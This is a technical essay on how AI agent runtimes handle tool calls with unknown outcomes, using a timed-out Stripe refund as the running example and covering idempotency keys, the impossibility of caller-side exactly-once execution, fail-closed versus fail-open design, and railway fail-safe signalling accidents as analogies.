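# When AI Agent Infrastructure Should Fail Closed, and What That Costs

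## What a timed-out tool call leaves unknown

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that acts by making tool calls, which are requests to outside software such as a payment service or a mail server. The runtime is ordinary software between the model and its tools that sends each call, records it and handles errors. A call's effect is the change it makes in the outside world, such as a refund or a delivered email. Sometimes the runtime sends a call and gets no answer, so its designers must decide beforehand what it does next. A runtime that fails closed stops until there is evidence of what happened, while one that fails open carries on without that evidence.

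Suppose a customer has paid $500 for an order and one item arrives broken. The shop's support agent requests a $200 refund. The runtime sends the request to the payment service, waits thirty seconds and gets no response. It can send the request again, record the refund as paid, try to reverse it, or hold everything until somebody finds out more.

Agents can already request refunds through tool calls. The payment company Stripe runs a server that gives agents access to its services. Stripe's guide to that server, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, lists creating a refund among the supported actions and notes that this needs human confirmation. The confirmation comes before the call, so it can't show whether the refund went through if the call times out.

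A card refund is also, for practical purposes, irreversible, meaning that no later action can fully undo its effect. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, staff can cancel some card refunds for a short period, but only by hand in Stripe's web dashboard. Software usually cannot cancel a card refund, because the cancellation call in Stripe's *Cancel a refund* works only while a refund is waiting for the customer to do something, such as supply bank details, and card refunds do not normally enter that state.

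### Five possible outcomes

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study of how agents recover from failed calls, distinguishes five things that may have happened to a request. The network may have lost the request, or the service may have crashed before acting on it, and in either case the customer has no refund. The service may instead have executed the request and the network lost the answer, so the customer has the $200 but the runtime has no record of success.

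The request may also still be in a queue or running on a slow server, and take effect after the runtime has stopped waiting, which is called a late commit. Li built simulated services to test how agents handle late commits. In one setting the request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, and in another the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours.

A call can be partially executed only if it contains more than one step. In Li's example, the first half of a batch of database rows is inserted before the timeout; the equivalent here would be one call for ten refunds, of which five go through. A call that looks like a single step can have the same problem. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) points out that a booking or a payment is one operation to the caller but may be a whole workflow for the provider. With Stripe, for example, a card refund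 can stay pending while the merchant's balance is too low, and if the customer's bank cannot process it, the money can take up to 30 days to come back. The designer therefore has to decide which event counts as the call's effect. In this example it is the creation of the refund at the payment service, and the runtime has to track separately whether the money reaches the customer.

Finally, the service may have executed the request twice because the network layer delivered it twice. Stripe allows several refunds against one charge as long as their total stays within it, so a duplicate $200 refund would go through on a $500 order but not on a $200 one. In Li's scheme, double delivery differs from the other cases because the runtime receives an ordinary success message. Nothing times out, so a rule for handling uncertain outcomes never applies. The request therefore has to carry an idempotency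 key from the start, an identifier that lets the service perform the request at most once, however often it arrives.

### Why the timeout looks the same

A timeout means only that the caller's time limit passed before it received an answer. The request may never have arrived, the answer may have been lost, or the service may still be working. In gRPC, a framework for calls between programs, the client and the server each determine separately whether a call succeeded, and their results can differ. For example, the server can finish its work and send a reply that reaches the client just after the deadline. According to Google Cloud's *Exception DeadlineExceededException (2.83.0)*, the reference entry for this error, a program can receive it even when an operation that changes the system has completed successfully.

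Some explicit errors are no more informative than a timeout. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells programmers to treat the outcome of a request that returns a 500 server error as indeterminate, since the operation may have had side effects. It adds that a restored connection is no evidence about the original request. Many other errors do establish the outcome. If Stripe rejects a request for an invalid access key or for exceeding the rate limit, execution never began, and the runtime can correct the problem and resend the request. The term "unknown outcome" applies only when the runtime has no authoritative evidence of whether an effect occurred or still will.

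The natural next step is a read-back, a query to the service to see whether the refund exists. If it does, the request succeeded. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of what agents do after a timeout, starts from the case where the query finds nothing. A "not found" from a service with weak guarantees could mean that the request failed for good, is still running, or has finished but does not yet show up in searches. Li proves that checking alone cannot remove this ambiguity unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in flight.

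Cancelling the request does not remove the uncertainty either. The Model Context Protocol is a standard through which many agents reach their tools, and its *Cancellation* (2026) says that when the time limit passes, the sender should cancel the request and stop waiting. The server should then stop processing, but this does not undo what it has already done, and it may ignore the cancellation if the work is complete or cannot be interrupted. The client should ignore any response that arrives afterwards. If that response confirms that the $200 refund went out, a client that follows the standard discards the confirmation, and the runtime has to get the same fact from somewhere else.

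### Three errors under an unknown outcome

Trofimov and Novikov distinguish between what happened and the information the runtime has about it. The refund either happened or did not, and "unknown" describes only the runtime's information. The damage comes from acting as though that information were more complete than it is. They derive three errors, labeled A1 to A3, from the three ways a runtime can force a conclusion: issue the operation again, proceed as if it had worked, or compensate for it.

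Sending the refund again produces a duplicate (A1) if the first request went through or is about to. Li counts a duplicate even if somebody later reverses it, because a customer who got a double charge back was still charged twice. In Li's tests, the strongest models sent a duplicate in 56% of episodes where the original request was still in flight. Trofimov and Novikov add that if a model composes the second request afresh, it may not match the first. The second request could refund a different amount, which is harder to recognise as a repeat. An idempotency key can prevent the duplicate. Stripe advises callers to repeat an unanswered request with the same key and the same details within 24 hours, and warns that a new key can start a second operation.

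If the first request failed, assuming it succeeded produces an omission (A2), a required effect that never happens. The agent closes the ticket and perhaps writes to the customer that the money is on its way, but no refund exists. Trofimov and Novikov count only omissions that occur because the runtime treats an unconfirmed outcome as a success. They exclude planning mistakes, such as an agent forgetting to issue the refund, and bugs, such as a runtime closing the ticket despite clear evidence of failure.

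Cancelling blindly (A3) is the pessimistic counterpart. Because the refund may have gone wrong, the runtime tries to restore a clean state through compensation, a later action meant to cancel an earlier effect. Stripe's cancellation call requires the refund's identifier, which would normally have come in the response the runtime never received, so the remaining option is to charge the customer $200. If the refund never happened, that charge cancels nothing and leaves the customer $200 worse off than before the complaint. Trofimov and Novikov count the compensation as an error as soon as the runtime issues it, even if the balance comes out right, because the runtime had no information that justified it. They make an exception for a compensating tool that itself checks for the original operation and acts only if it finds it.

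On a $500 order, the customer should end up having paid $300, or $500 if the runtime is meant to reverse the refund and start again.

| What the runtime does | Refund never executed | Refund executed, answer lost | Refund still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it again without a key | $300 | $100 | $100 |
| Records it as paid | $500, file closed | $300 | $300 |
| Charges $200 to reverse it | $700 | $500 | $500 |
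| Holds it as unsettled | $500, file open | $300 | $300 |

Each of the first three rows is harmless in at least one column, which is why these errors persist in working systems. If nearly all of a service's timeouts come from requests that never arrived, blindly retrying will look fine for months. The columns are not equally likely, and the runtime usually can't tell from one timeout how likely each is.

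Databases have had in-doubt transactions for decades, but the doubt is temporary because the participants run a recovery protocol that settles it. A third-party tool runs no such protocol with the agent's runtime. As Trofimov and Novikov note, the outcome of a timed-out call stays unknown until the tool provides a way to resolve it, such as a status query or a safe way to repeat the request.

### Failing closed and failing open

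When there is doubt about an action, a runtime that fails closed does not perform or repeat it, or start work that depends on it, until evidence settles the doubt. A runtime that fails open carries on by repeating the action, assuming that it succeeded, or running it without the usual check. In Trofimov and Novikov's scheme, waiting, querying the service and escalating to a person create none of the three errors, and a runtime that fails closed takes only steps of this kind.

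The clause about dependent work is easy to overlook. A team worried about double payments may configure its runtime never to repeat a refund and consider that cautious. But if the runtime then marks a timed-out refund as done and lets the agent go on to the email and the ticket, it has failed open, replacing the risk of a duplicate refund with the risk of a missing one.

Liu and colleagues build this distinction into their scoring. Two of the actions open to a model in their test are "stop", which marks the recovery as complete, and "unresolved", which ends the attempt without claiming that the work is done. Neither sends another request, so both always leave the same number of effects, which is zero if the original request failed for good. A scorer who counted only duplicates would therefore rate the two actions equally. But only "unresolved" leaves an open item on record that a person or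 a later check can pick up.

Failing closed does not prevent omissions. In the last row of the table, if the refund never executed, the customer is still missing $200 until somebody acts on the open file. If nobody looks at a held refund, the customer is no better off than if it had been forgotten. Trofimov and Novikov make the general point that waiting avoids the choice among bad actions but gives up on reaching a conclusion.

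### Doubt before an action and doubt after it

The same choice can arise before the runtime has sent anything. Some runtimes run a policy check to decide whether the agent may make a particular tool call, and log the decisions for auditors. Either the check or the log can be out of service when the agent wants to issue the refund. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that writes each decision to its log before releasing the answer, and returns an error if the write fails. The software on the agent's side then refuses the call if it is set to "closed", or, if it is set to "open_with_alert", saves a note that the call ran without a decision and then lets it run. The product's documentation recommends "closed" for every role whose policy is supposed to block calls, but the default is "open_with_alert".

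If the policy check is down and the runtime refuses to send the request for the $200 refund, then the refund certainly hasn't been made. The agent can ask again when the service is back, so the only consequence is delay. After a timeout, the money may already have left, even if the runtime does nothing more. The runtime needs evidence about that specific refund, because the service coming back doesn't show whether it went through.

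One refund can run into both problems. The log helps establish whether the refund was allowed, but it is a poor guide to whether the refund happened. In Shaw's tests of 155,946 requests, the log recorded decisions for 287 requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions reached the client after its two-second deadline. Under the "closed" setting, calls like these do not run, even though the log may show them as allowed. A log entry permitting the $200 refund therefore does not show that the customer received it.

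## Why exactly-once execution cannot be guaranteed from the caller's side

Exactly-once execution would mean that the customer with the broken item gets exactly one $200 refund, whatever goes wrong in the network or the machines. A runtime cannot guarantee this by itself, however carefully it is written. Most of the reasons predate AI agents by decades. They concern different faults (lost messages, crashes, delays), and a remedy for one may not help with another.

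### Lost messages and the two generals

In the two generals problem, two armies camp in separate valleys near an enemy city. They win if they attack together, but an army that attacks alone is destroyed. The generals can communicate only by sending messengers through a valley held by the enemy, who may capture any of them. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the problem in 1975 with two groups of gangsters instead of armies, and Gray (1978) gave it its current name in *Notes on data base operating systems*.

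General A sends General B the message "attack at nine". A does not know whether it arrived, so A needs a confirmation before attacking. B sends one but does not know whether it arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it. A can acknowledge the confirmation, but then A does not know whether the acknowledgment arrived.

So far, the argument rules out only one obvious scheme. To rule out all of them, suppose a fixed procedure sometimes leads to an attack and guarantees that the generals either both attack or both stay. Among the runs that end in a joint attack, take one in which the fewest messages got through. At least one must have got through, or B would have attacked at an hour nobody had told B about. Say the last one went from A to B. Now replay the run, but let the enemy capture that messenger and every later one. A sees exactly what A saw before, so A attacks, and the guarantee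 means B must attack too. But one fewer message got through in this joint attack than in the run with the fewest, which is a contradiction, so no such procedure exists.

Sending a hundred messengers makes failure unlikely, but the impossibility proof still applies. Dahlin's notes for a systems course at the University of Texas give moving $100 from a bank account to a card account as an example of the two generals problem. According to the notes, the guarantee is impossible even if every message gets through and no machine crashes, because the generals cannot know in advance that this will happen.

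A refund is easier than a joint attack in one respect, because the payment service can pay as soon as the request arrives, and it usually does little harm if the runtime receives confirmation an hour later. The runtime can keep querying the service, and an answer will probably get through eventually. But the argument shows that no fixed number of messages can guarantee that the runtime's file and the service's ledger will agree by a given deadline.

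### A crash between the effect and the record

Now suppose the network is perfect and only machines fail. The runtime has to write a record of the refund to disk for that record to survive a restart. The refund and the record are separate events on separate machines, so one of them comes first.

If the runtime writes "refund issued" and crashes before sending the request, it finds the entry after restarting and moves on, so the customer gets nothing. If it sends the request first and crashes before writing the entry, it sends the request again after restarting, so the customer is refunded twice and gets $400. Engineers call the first behaviour at-most-once and the second at-least-once. Writing one entry before the call and another after it does not solve the problem. If the runtime crashes between the two, the first entry shows that the refund was started, but the runtime still cannot tell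 whether it went through.

The same thing happens on the service's side. A common teaching example is a print server, which must print a text and send the client a completion message. That message, the printing and a crash can occur in six orders, according to slides from the University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA). Slides from Florida International University (FIU) combine two server strategies, printing first or reporting first, with four strategies for what the client does after the server restarts. The table gives the number of copies printed in each case, assuming that the network loses no messages.

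| After the restart, the client sends the job again | Server reports, then prints: crash after both / between / before both | Server prints, then reports: crash after both / between / before both |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 / 1 |
| Never | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 0 |
| Only if it got the completion message | 2 / 1 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 0 |
| Only if it did not get the message | 1 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 2 / 1 |

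No cell reads 1 / 1 / 1. The client in the last row is the sensible one, and it fails only when the crash falls between reporting and printing. It then gets no copy if the server reports first and two copies if the server prints first. The client cannot change this, because the server sets the order.

The service can avoid this problem if it can make the effect and the record of it a single event. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a change of state that happens completely or not at all and that survives failures. If a refund and the note that the service has handled the request are rows in the service's database, one transaction can write both, and a crash leaves both or neither. The runtime cannot do this from outside, because its log and the service's ledger are different databases with different owners.

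Physical actions are harder to execute exactly once because a database cannot roll them back. Gray requires the device that acts to record that it has done so and ignore any repeat of the command. This puts the record as close to the action as possible, but if the device loses power after acting and before recording, the record won't show that the action happened, as with the print server.

### Why a better network or queue does not help

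A layer between the caller and the receiving application, such as a more reliable network or a message queue that filters out duplicates, cannot guarantee exactly-once execution on its own. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why. It argues that some functions can be implemented completely and correctly only with the knowledge and help of the applications at the two ends. A layer between them can provide an incomplete version, which may be worth having for speed.

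"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. The network can check every packet, but the disk may misread the file, a program may garble it while copying, or either computer may crash halfway. In the paper's careful solution, the receiving program reads the finished copy back from its disk, computes a checksum and sends it to the sender for comparison. Once that check exists, a more reliable network only reduces how often the programs have to start over. At M.I.T., programmers relied on a network that checked data on each hop between gateways. One gateway was swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data in its own memory, where no check applied. The swaps corrupted source files of an operating system, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

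The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement for each message it delivered, but these were of little use to applications. An application needs to know whether the other computer acted on the message, and only the application at the far end can report that. Similarly, an acknowledgement that the $200 request reached the payment company's servers doesn't prove that the refund was made.

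The other example concerns duplicates. A network can suppress the copies that its own retransmissions create. But if an application times out and sends its request again, the network handles the two requests as different messages and drops neither. Saltzer and colleagues mention a user who gets no response from a remote computer and starts a second login. Similarly, two requests to refund $200 on the same order may be one refund sent twice or two refunds for two broken items. The runtime has the information about which was intended, and the service has the record of what it has already paid, so neither has both unless the other sends its part.

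*Problem Set 1*, an exercise for a University of Washington course on distributed systems, describes a router that crashes while a client is sending an operation, which resets the connection. When the connection comes back, the client has to decide whether to send the operation again. TCP, the protocol that resends lost packets on the internet, cannot help with that decision.

### Proposition 1: checking is not enough without a time limit

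In a read-back, the runtime queries for the refund and sends it again only if the query does not find it. Li's Proposition 1 shows why this can fail when requests may stay in progress for an unlimited time.

Suppose a caller sends a write that is not safe to repeat to a service that does not accept idempotency keys, and the request times out at time t₀. The write may never execute, or it may execute late, at t₀ + δ. The service's listings may also lag, so that a query shows only what had happened λ earlier. Consider any policy that acts only on what the caller observes and always completes the task within some time T if the original write never executes. That policy produces a duplicate whenever the original write executes late with a delay δ greater than T + λ.

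In the first world the original request never executes, so the policy can complete the task only by sending the request again, which it does by t₀ + T at the latest. In the second world the original has not executed by then either. Every query has returned the same result in both worlds, so the policy acts the same way and sends the request again. When the original executes later, the request has executed twice. Choosing at random does not help, because a policy that is certain to complete the task in the first world must send the request again whatever the random outcome.

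Suppose the shop used a payment service without keys. The refund request times out at 12:00, and the service's list of refunds runs two minutes behind. The runtime's policy is to check the list at 12:05 and 12:10 and to resend the request if neither check finds the refund. T is then ten minutes, and any delay over twelve minutes, such as fifteen, is long enough for the second world.

| Time | The request never executes | The request executes at 12:15 |
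|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Timeout | Timeout |
| 12:05 | No refund on the list | No refund on the list |
| 12:10 | No refund on the list; runtime sends again; customer has $200 | No refund on the list; runtime sends again; customer has $200 |
| 12:15 | Nothing happens | Original executes; customer has $400 |

If the runtime checked for an hour instead of ten minutes, a delay of an hour and a quarter in the right-hand column would produce the same result. Whatever checking period the policy sets, the delay can be longer.

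Li's condition is stricter than the argument requires. If the original request executes at 12:09, the check at 12:10 misses the refund because it shows the list as it stood at 12:08, and the runtime still sends a duplicate. A lagging list therefore adds to the danger.

A known limit on the delay does solve the problem. If the service guarantees that it will execute or discard the request within Δ of the timeout, the runtime can wait for Δ + λ and then check. With a limit of ten minutes, if the refund is not on the list at 12:12, it never will be, and the runtime can safely send the request again. The runtime must then wait twelve minutes after every unanswered call. But few services document such a limit, and a designer who guesses one risks duplicates whenever the delay is longer than the guess. In Li's simulations, with delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in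 16% of episodes. A service could create the limit by refusing to execute any request older than a stated age.

### Proposition 2: what a key has to satisfy

The runtime can attach an idempotency key to show that two requests are meant as one refund, which the service could not otherwise determine. Li's Proposition 2 covers a service that executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome when the key is repeated, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. With such a service, the runtime can resend the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement. At most one copy takes effect because they all carry the same key, including any still in a queue, and at least one does because the runtime keeps sending until it receives confirmation of success. In the example above, the service would pay the refund at 12:10, and the original request would have no effect when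 it surfaced at 12:15.

This is a strong result, but it depends on conditions that real systems can break.

Every attempt, including the first, must carry the same key. If the first request has no key, the service cannot match the retry to it. The runtime must also store the key before sending anything, so that the key survives if the runtime crashes. AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, a guide for programmers who build long-running workflows, warns that a key generated outside a recorded step changes when the workflow restarts.

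The details of the request have to stay the same too. Li's simulated billing service, like Stripe, rejects a known key that arrives with different parameters. If the model redrafts the refund as $180, the rejection prevents a second payment, but the runtime still has to interpret the error. AWS advises programmers to treat a duplicate-request error on a retry as success, since it usually means that the first attempt went through. That isn't certain enough to justify closing a customer's file, so it is safer to treat an error as success only if the service documents it as meaning "already completed", and not if it means "same key, different details" or "still running".

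The service must still have the key stored when the runtime resends a request. The proposition sets no expiry date, but services do not keep keys forever. Suppose a service deletes keys after 24 hours, and the runtime goes down on Friday evening before receiving a response to a refund request. When the runtime resends the request on Monday with the same key, the service treats it as new. The runtime therefore still has a limited time to retry, although a published limit of a day is much easier to work with than an unknown one of minutes or hours.

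Finally, the service has to enforce the key as well as accept it in the request. Recording the key and making the refund are again two separate steps, and the service can crash between them unless one transaction covers both. Similarly, a server that keeps its list of handled requests only in memory loses the list when it restarts, and then accepts duplicates (Princeton lecture slides, 2024).

Even when all of these conditions hold, Proposition 2 sets no limit on how long the caller may have to keep retrying before it gets an acknowledgement. The key makes those retries harmless, but they may go on for a long time if the service is down, and no protocol can do better because of the two generals problem.

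### Four limits for tools seen only from outside

Li's propositions concern a single write. Trofimov and Novikov consider whole workflows and describe four guarantees that a runtime cannot make if it can only call its tools and read their responses. They present these limits as consequences of their definitions and leave formal proofs for later. Two of the limits, on unknown outcomes and joint release, restate classical results about distributed systems.

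After an ambiguous call, a runtime cannot both finish the workflow and be sure of leaving no error behind unless it can establish one authoritative outcome, for example through a status query or a durable acknowledgement. Finishing the workflow without one risks a duplicate, an omission or a blind compensation. Abandoning it is also risky, because if the refund did go through, it remains in effect even though the workflow never officially finished. Li's first proposition also requires the status query to be able to report that the request has failed and will never execute.

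In late 2025 the Model Context Protocol gained an experimental feature called tasks, in which the server returns an identifier that the client can use to ask for the final status. This helps with slow operations, but the message carrying the identifier can itself get lost. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the unknown outcome has then only moved one request earlier.

Another limit applies when two agents act on the same thing and the order matters. Suppose one agent emails a customer that the shop has approved a claim, and another emails that it has refused the claim. The customer will probably believe whichever email arrives last. The runtime could undo reversible effects and redo them in the right order, but it can't undo an email. The only general remedy is to prevent the actions from happening in the wrong order, either by routing both agents through something that decides the order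 or by holding one action back until the other is final.

Compensation also can't undo what other people do in response to an effect. In one example, a supplier receives an offer and acts on it before the buyer's agent withdraws it. The withdrawal cancels the offer but does not undo what the supplier has already done, which the runtime may never detect. The runtime can control only when outsiders first see an effect.

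The last limit is that a runtime cannot perform irreversible actions through different tools atomically, so some may happen without the others. For example, an agent might buy a non-refundable flight from one company and then try to book a non-refundable hotel room from another. If the runtime crashes after the first purchase, or the second company permanently refuses the booking, the customer has a flight but no room. Booking the room first risks leaving the customer with a room but no flight. Idempotency keys do not help, because even if one purchase happens exactly once and the other fails cleanly, the customer still has only one of the two bookings.

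All-or-none release works only if the tools support it. In the standard method, two-phase commit, a coordinator first asks every participant to prepare and confirm that it can carry out its part, then tells them to proceed only if all have agreed. Most tools have no equivalent of the first phase, though a hotel that grants a temporary hold comes close. Even when every tool supports two-phase commit, the protocol blocks if the coordinator fails, which is how databases end up with in-doubt transactions. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) notes this problem and discusses an alternative that spreads the decision over several machines and keeps working as long as a majority of them do.

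### What "exactly once" means on a product page

Oracle's *ONC+ RPC Developer's Guide* (2014) lists three possibilities for how often a remote call runs: exactly once, at most once and at least once. It states that the product provides at-least-once execution, so procedures must be safe to repeat. According to the Princeton slides, exactly-once execution requires the client to resend requests, the server to filter duplicates, and both to save their state to disk so that it survives a crash. Because this depends on work by the server, a product that runs only on the caller's side can keep its own records consistent but cannot extend that guarantee to a payment service that does not take part.

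AWS's durable execution software divides a workflow into steps and saves checkpoints as it runs, so that it can replay the workflow after an interruption. Programmers make the choice themselves by selecting one of two settings for each step.

Under at-least-once execution, the default, the software starts saving a START checkpoint and runs the step without waiting for confirmation of the save. If an interruption stops the step before it completes, the replay runs it again. AWS recommends this for reads, for database writes that are safe to repeat, and for calls that carry an idempotency key. A programmer who uses the default for card charges without an idempotency key will charge some customers twice.

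Under at-most-once, the software runs a step only after the checkpoint is safely stored. If the replay finds a step that started but never finished, it raises a StepInterrupted error instead of running the step again. AWS recommends at-most-once for card charges, one-off text messages and other calls that are unsafe to repeat. The limit applies to each attempt, so an automatic retry would still run the step again. AWS therefore tells programmers to turn retries off as well.

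These two settings correspond to the two orders in the crash argument. One relies on a record of completion, which can only come after the effect, and the other on a record of the start, which comes before it. At-most-once without retries runs the step either once or not at all. If the machine fails after storing the checkpoint but before sending the payment request, the customer is never charged. The same page is therefore wrong to warn that this combination will "guarantee the step runs exactly once end-to-end". It is correct in another passage, which states that neither setting guarantees exactly one run across the workflow.

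StepInterrupted can mean either that a charge was never sent or that it went through just before the crash. The outcome is unknown, so it is dangerous for programmers to treat the error as a failed charge. A workflow that catches it and marks the order as unpaid has failed open, even though its author chose the cautious setting.

### Safety or guaranteed completion

Li's first proposition assumes that the policy always completes the task when the original request never executed, but a designer is free to drop that assumption. A runtime that never resends an unanswered request will not create a duplicate by retrying, however long the delay. But if the network lost the request, the customer waits for a refund that never comes. A runtime that resends will complete the refund in that case, but it will pay the customer twice when the original request also executes.

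So without help from the service, a caller can guarantee safety, meaning no duplicates from its own retries, or completion, but not both. Failing closed keeps safety and gives up guaranteed completion. Passing the case to a member of staff does not by itself remove the choice. Someone who opens the list of refunds at 12:10 sees the same empty list that the runtime received, and can do better only with information the runtime lacked, for instance by asking the payment company to find the request and cancel it.

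## How railways treat uncertainty, and how far the comparison holds

Railways had to choose between safety and guaranteed completion long before computers existed, and they mostly chose safety. A signaller who cannot tell whether a stretch of track is empty does not let a train into it. Designers deciding how a runtime should handle an unanswered call can learn from the equipment that enforces this rule, the procedures for when that equipment breaks, and the accidents that happened anyway.

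### Equipment that stops trains when it breaks

Signalling divides a line into sections and normally lets only one train at a time into each. Many railways use a track circuit to tell whether a section is empty. A power source at one end sends a current along one rail, through a relay (an electrically operated switch) at the far end, and back along the other rail. While the current flows, the relay stays closed and the signal can show green. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and the current takes that shorter path. Without current, the relay opens and the signal turns red.

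A blown fuse, a stolen cable or a broken rail also cuts off the relay's current. A failed track circuit therefore normally acts as if a train were present (Network Rail, *Track circuits explained*, 2019). Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, describes the circuit as detecting the absence of a train. This description is accurate because the current is positive evidence that the section is empty.

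The automatic air brake follows the same principle. A pipe of compressed air runs the length of the train, and each vehicle has its own tank of air. Full pressure in the pipe keeps the brakes off. When the pressure drops, a valve on each vehicle applies the brakes by letting air from the tank into the brake cylinder. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. A burst hose has the same effect, so if a train breaks in two, both halves stop.

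A mechanical signal has an arm that the signaller moves to "clear" with a lever and a long wire. If the wire breaks, a weight returns the arm to "danger".

On a single line, where trains run in both directions on one track, the main danger is a head-on collision. The simplest protection is a single token, such as a metal staff marked with the names of the stations at each end. Drivers may enter the line only if they are carrying it. Later systems keep several tokens in machines at both ends, which are linked electrically so that only one token can be out at a time. If a token goes missing, trains stop until staff set up a substitute, often a named person who must ride on each train or authorise it in person.

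In all four cases, permission to move depends on something being present: a current, air pressure, tension in a wire, or an object in the driver's hand. If it is missing for any reason, the railway treats its absence as a sign of danger, and the train stops or stays where it is.

Rule books apply the same principle to people. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), a British public inquiry report, quotes the rules of the time, which required drivers to treat a stop signal as being at danger if it was missing or showed a white light instead of a coloured one. RailSafe's *Unreliable track circuit operation*, a rule for the Sydney network, also limits how old the evidence may be. Signallers must treat a track circuit as unreliable when no train has run over it for 72 hours, unless an engineer specifies another period. Rust on unused rails can prevent the next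 train's wheels from making good electrical contact.

### Right-side and wrong-side failures

Hidden calls a failure right-side if it is safe, such as a signal that stays red although the track is empty, and wrong-side if it is dangerous, such as a signal that shows green although a train is standing beyond it. The same distinction applies to a runtime deciding whether it can safely resend the request for a $200 refund.

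| What the system shows | Track empty, or first request will never take effect | Train present, or first request has taken effect or still may |
|---|---|---|
| Safe to proceed | Correct: the next train runs, or the runtime resends | Wrong-side failure: trains may collide, or the customer may get $400 |
| Not safe to proceed | Right-side failure: a train or a customer waits for no reason | Correct: the train waits, or the runtime does not resend |

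Fail-safe design makes more breakdowns right-side failures, though it doesn't make breakdowns rarer, and some wrong-side failures remain. Network Rail mentions crushed leaves and ice, which can form an insulating layer on the rails. If the layer keeps the wheels from connecting the two rails, the current still reaches the relay and the section looks empty even though a train is in it. A payment service's list of refunds fails in a similar way when it lags, because a refund that has already been made can be missing from it.

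### Running trains when the equipment has failed

If trains could never pass a red signal, one blown fuse could close a line for hours. Railways therefore let signallers authorise drivers to pass one. The signaller first checks whatever can be checked, and the driver then usually goes slowly enough to stop short of an obstruction. On the Washington Metro, a manually driven train that received no speed commands could proceed with the control centre's permission, but at no more than 14 mph, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). The driver's view of the track replaces the missing electrical evidence, and the speed limit allows for how far the driver can see.

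Germany also has a substitute signal, a light that lets a train pass a main signal at danger. According to a Bundestag paper, dispatchers use it to control trains when the signalling fails. The driver does not have to proceed on sight, so safety depends on the dispatcher having checked that the track is clear.

Axle counters need a different procedure. They are slowly replacing track circuits, according to Railway News' *What is a Track Circuit?*, although they cannot detect a broken rail. Sensors at each end of a section count the wheels entering and leaving, and the section shows as clear when the totals match. An axle counter therefore relies on a record of past movements and does not sense a train standing between the sensors. If a power cut erases the count, the section shows as occupied even if it is empty, and it stays that way after the power returns.

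Staff then have to reset the counter. Procedures differ between railways, but typically someone must first confirm from other evidence that the section is empty, for example by checking that the last train came out complete. Some systems still show the section as occupied after the reset, until one train has gone through cautiously and the counts have matched. If staff reset the counter while a train is still inside, they turn a right-side failure into a wrong-side one.

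This is the closest of the railway procedures to handling an unanswered tool call. The runtime's log contains a request but no reply, like a train that the sensors counted in but not out. Neither restarting the runtime nor deleting the entry establishes what happened. The entry should stay open until there is evidence about that particular request.

### Clapham Junction, 1988

On 12 December 1988 a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary one near Clapham Junction in London, then struck a third train coming the other way. The accident killed 35 people and injured nearly 500.

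Two weeks earlier, a technician had wired up a new signal, WF138. An old wire ran directly from one relay to a fuse. The new circuit was to pass through a new relay as well, which would open when a train entered the first stretch of track beyond the signal. The technician should have disconnected the old wire at both ends, but he left it connected at the fuse and pushed the other end aside without cutting it back or tying it down. On the day before the accident, work on a neighbouring relay disturbed the wire, and its bare end touched its old terminal. Current could now bypass the new relay, so the signal no longer turned red when a train arrived and the relay opened.

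Twenty-eight trains ran along the line that morning before the two that collided. The fault did no harm while the trains were far enough apart, because the signal would have been green anyway. A few drivers noticed signals changing in an unusual order, but they assumed the signalman had a reason and did not report it. Hidden preferred the evidence of an expert who considered that reasonable.

The driver of the train that was hit had seen signal WF138 turn red, and he stopped at the next signal to telephone the signalman. He relied on WF138 to protect his train from behind, but it was showing the following train a signal to proceed, so his cautious decision to stop left his train standing on the one stretch of track without protection.

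A runtime can have a bypass like this. Suppose a team adds a rule that holds any refund request the payment service hasn't answered, but older code still retries failed requests. The customer still gets two refunds, even though the new rule works. Testing the rule by itself would not reveal the problem, just as testing the relay would not have revealed the wire. The team needs to test the whole system by withholding the payment service's answer and counting how many refunds go out.

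Such lessons are also easy to forget. *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, found similarities between the causes of a 2017 collision and those of the Clapham accident, and expressed concern that the railway industry might be forgetting the lessons of the Clapham inquiry.

### Fort Totten, 2009

On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people on the moving train died, including its operator, and emergency services took 52 people to hospital.

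The track circuits there sent an audio-frequency signal through the rails. At one circuit, faulty electronics generated a stray signal that travelled from the transmitter to the receiver through the equipment rack instead of the rails. It resembled the real signal closely enough to keep the relay energised while a train was on the track. The circuit was 738 feet long and a six-car train is about 450 feet long, so an entire train could fit inside the circuit and go undetected.

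According to an investigation summary quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *US safety board determines DC Metro crash was failure*, the circuit had been wrongly showing "vacant" for five days, since technicians replaced a component and increased the transmitter's power. The system sent speed commands only to trains it detected, and a train without commands defaulted to 0 mph. On the day of the accident, this fail-safe measure stopped a slow-moving train where the system could not detect it.

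The train behind had also stopped. After 39 seconds its speed command went back up from 0 to 55 mph, and the collision followed about 48 seconds later. The equipment that calculated the commands used only the current readings from the track circuits, so nothing flagged that a train had entered the section and never left. The control centre's software tracked trains over time. But if a train vanished from the readings for 30 seconds, the software deleted it from the display without an alarm, because faulty circuits created more than a thousand false trains a week.

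The NTSB also found that the same type of fault had caused two near-collisions elsewhere on the network in 2005. The Metro had developed a better test in response, but none of the technicians the investigators interviewed knew about it.

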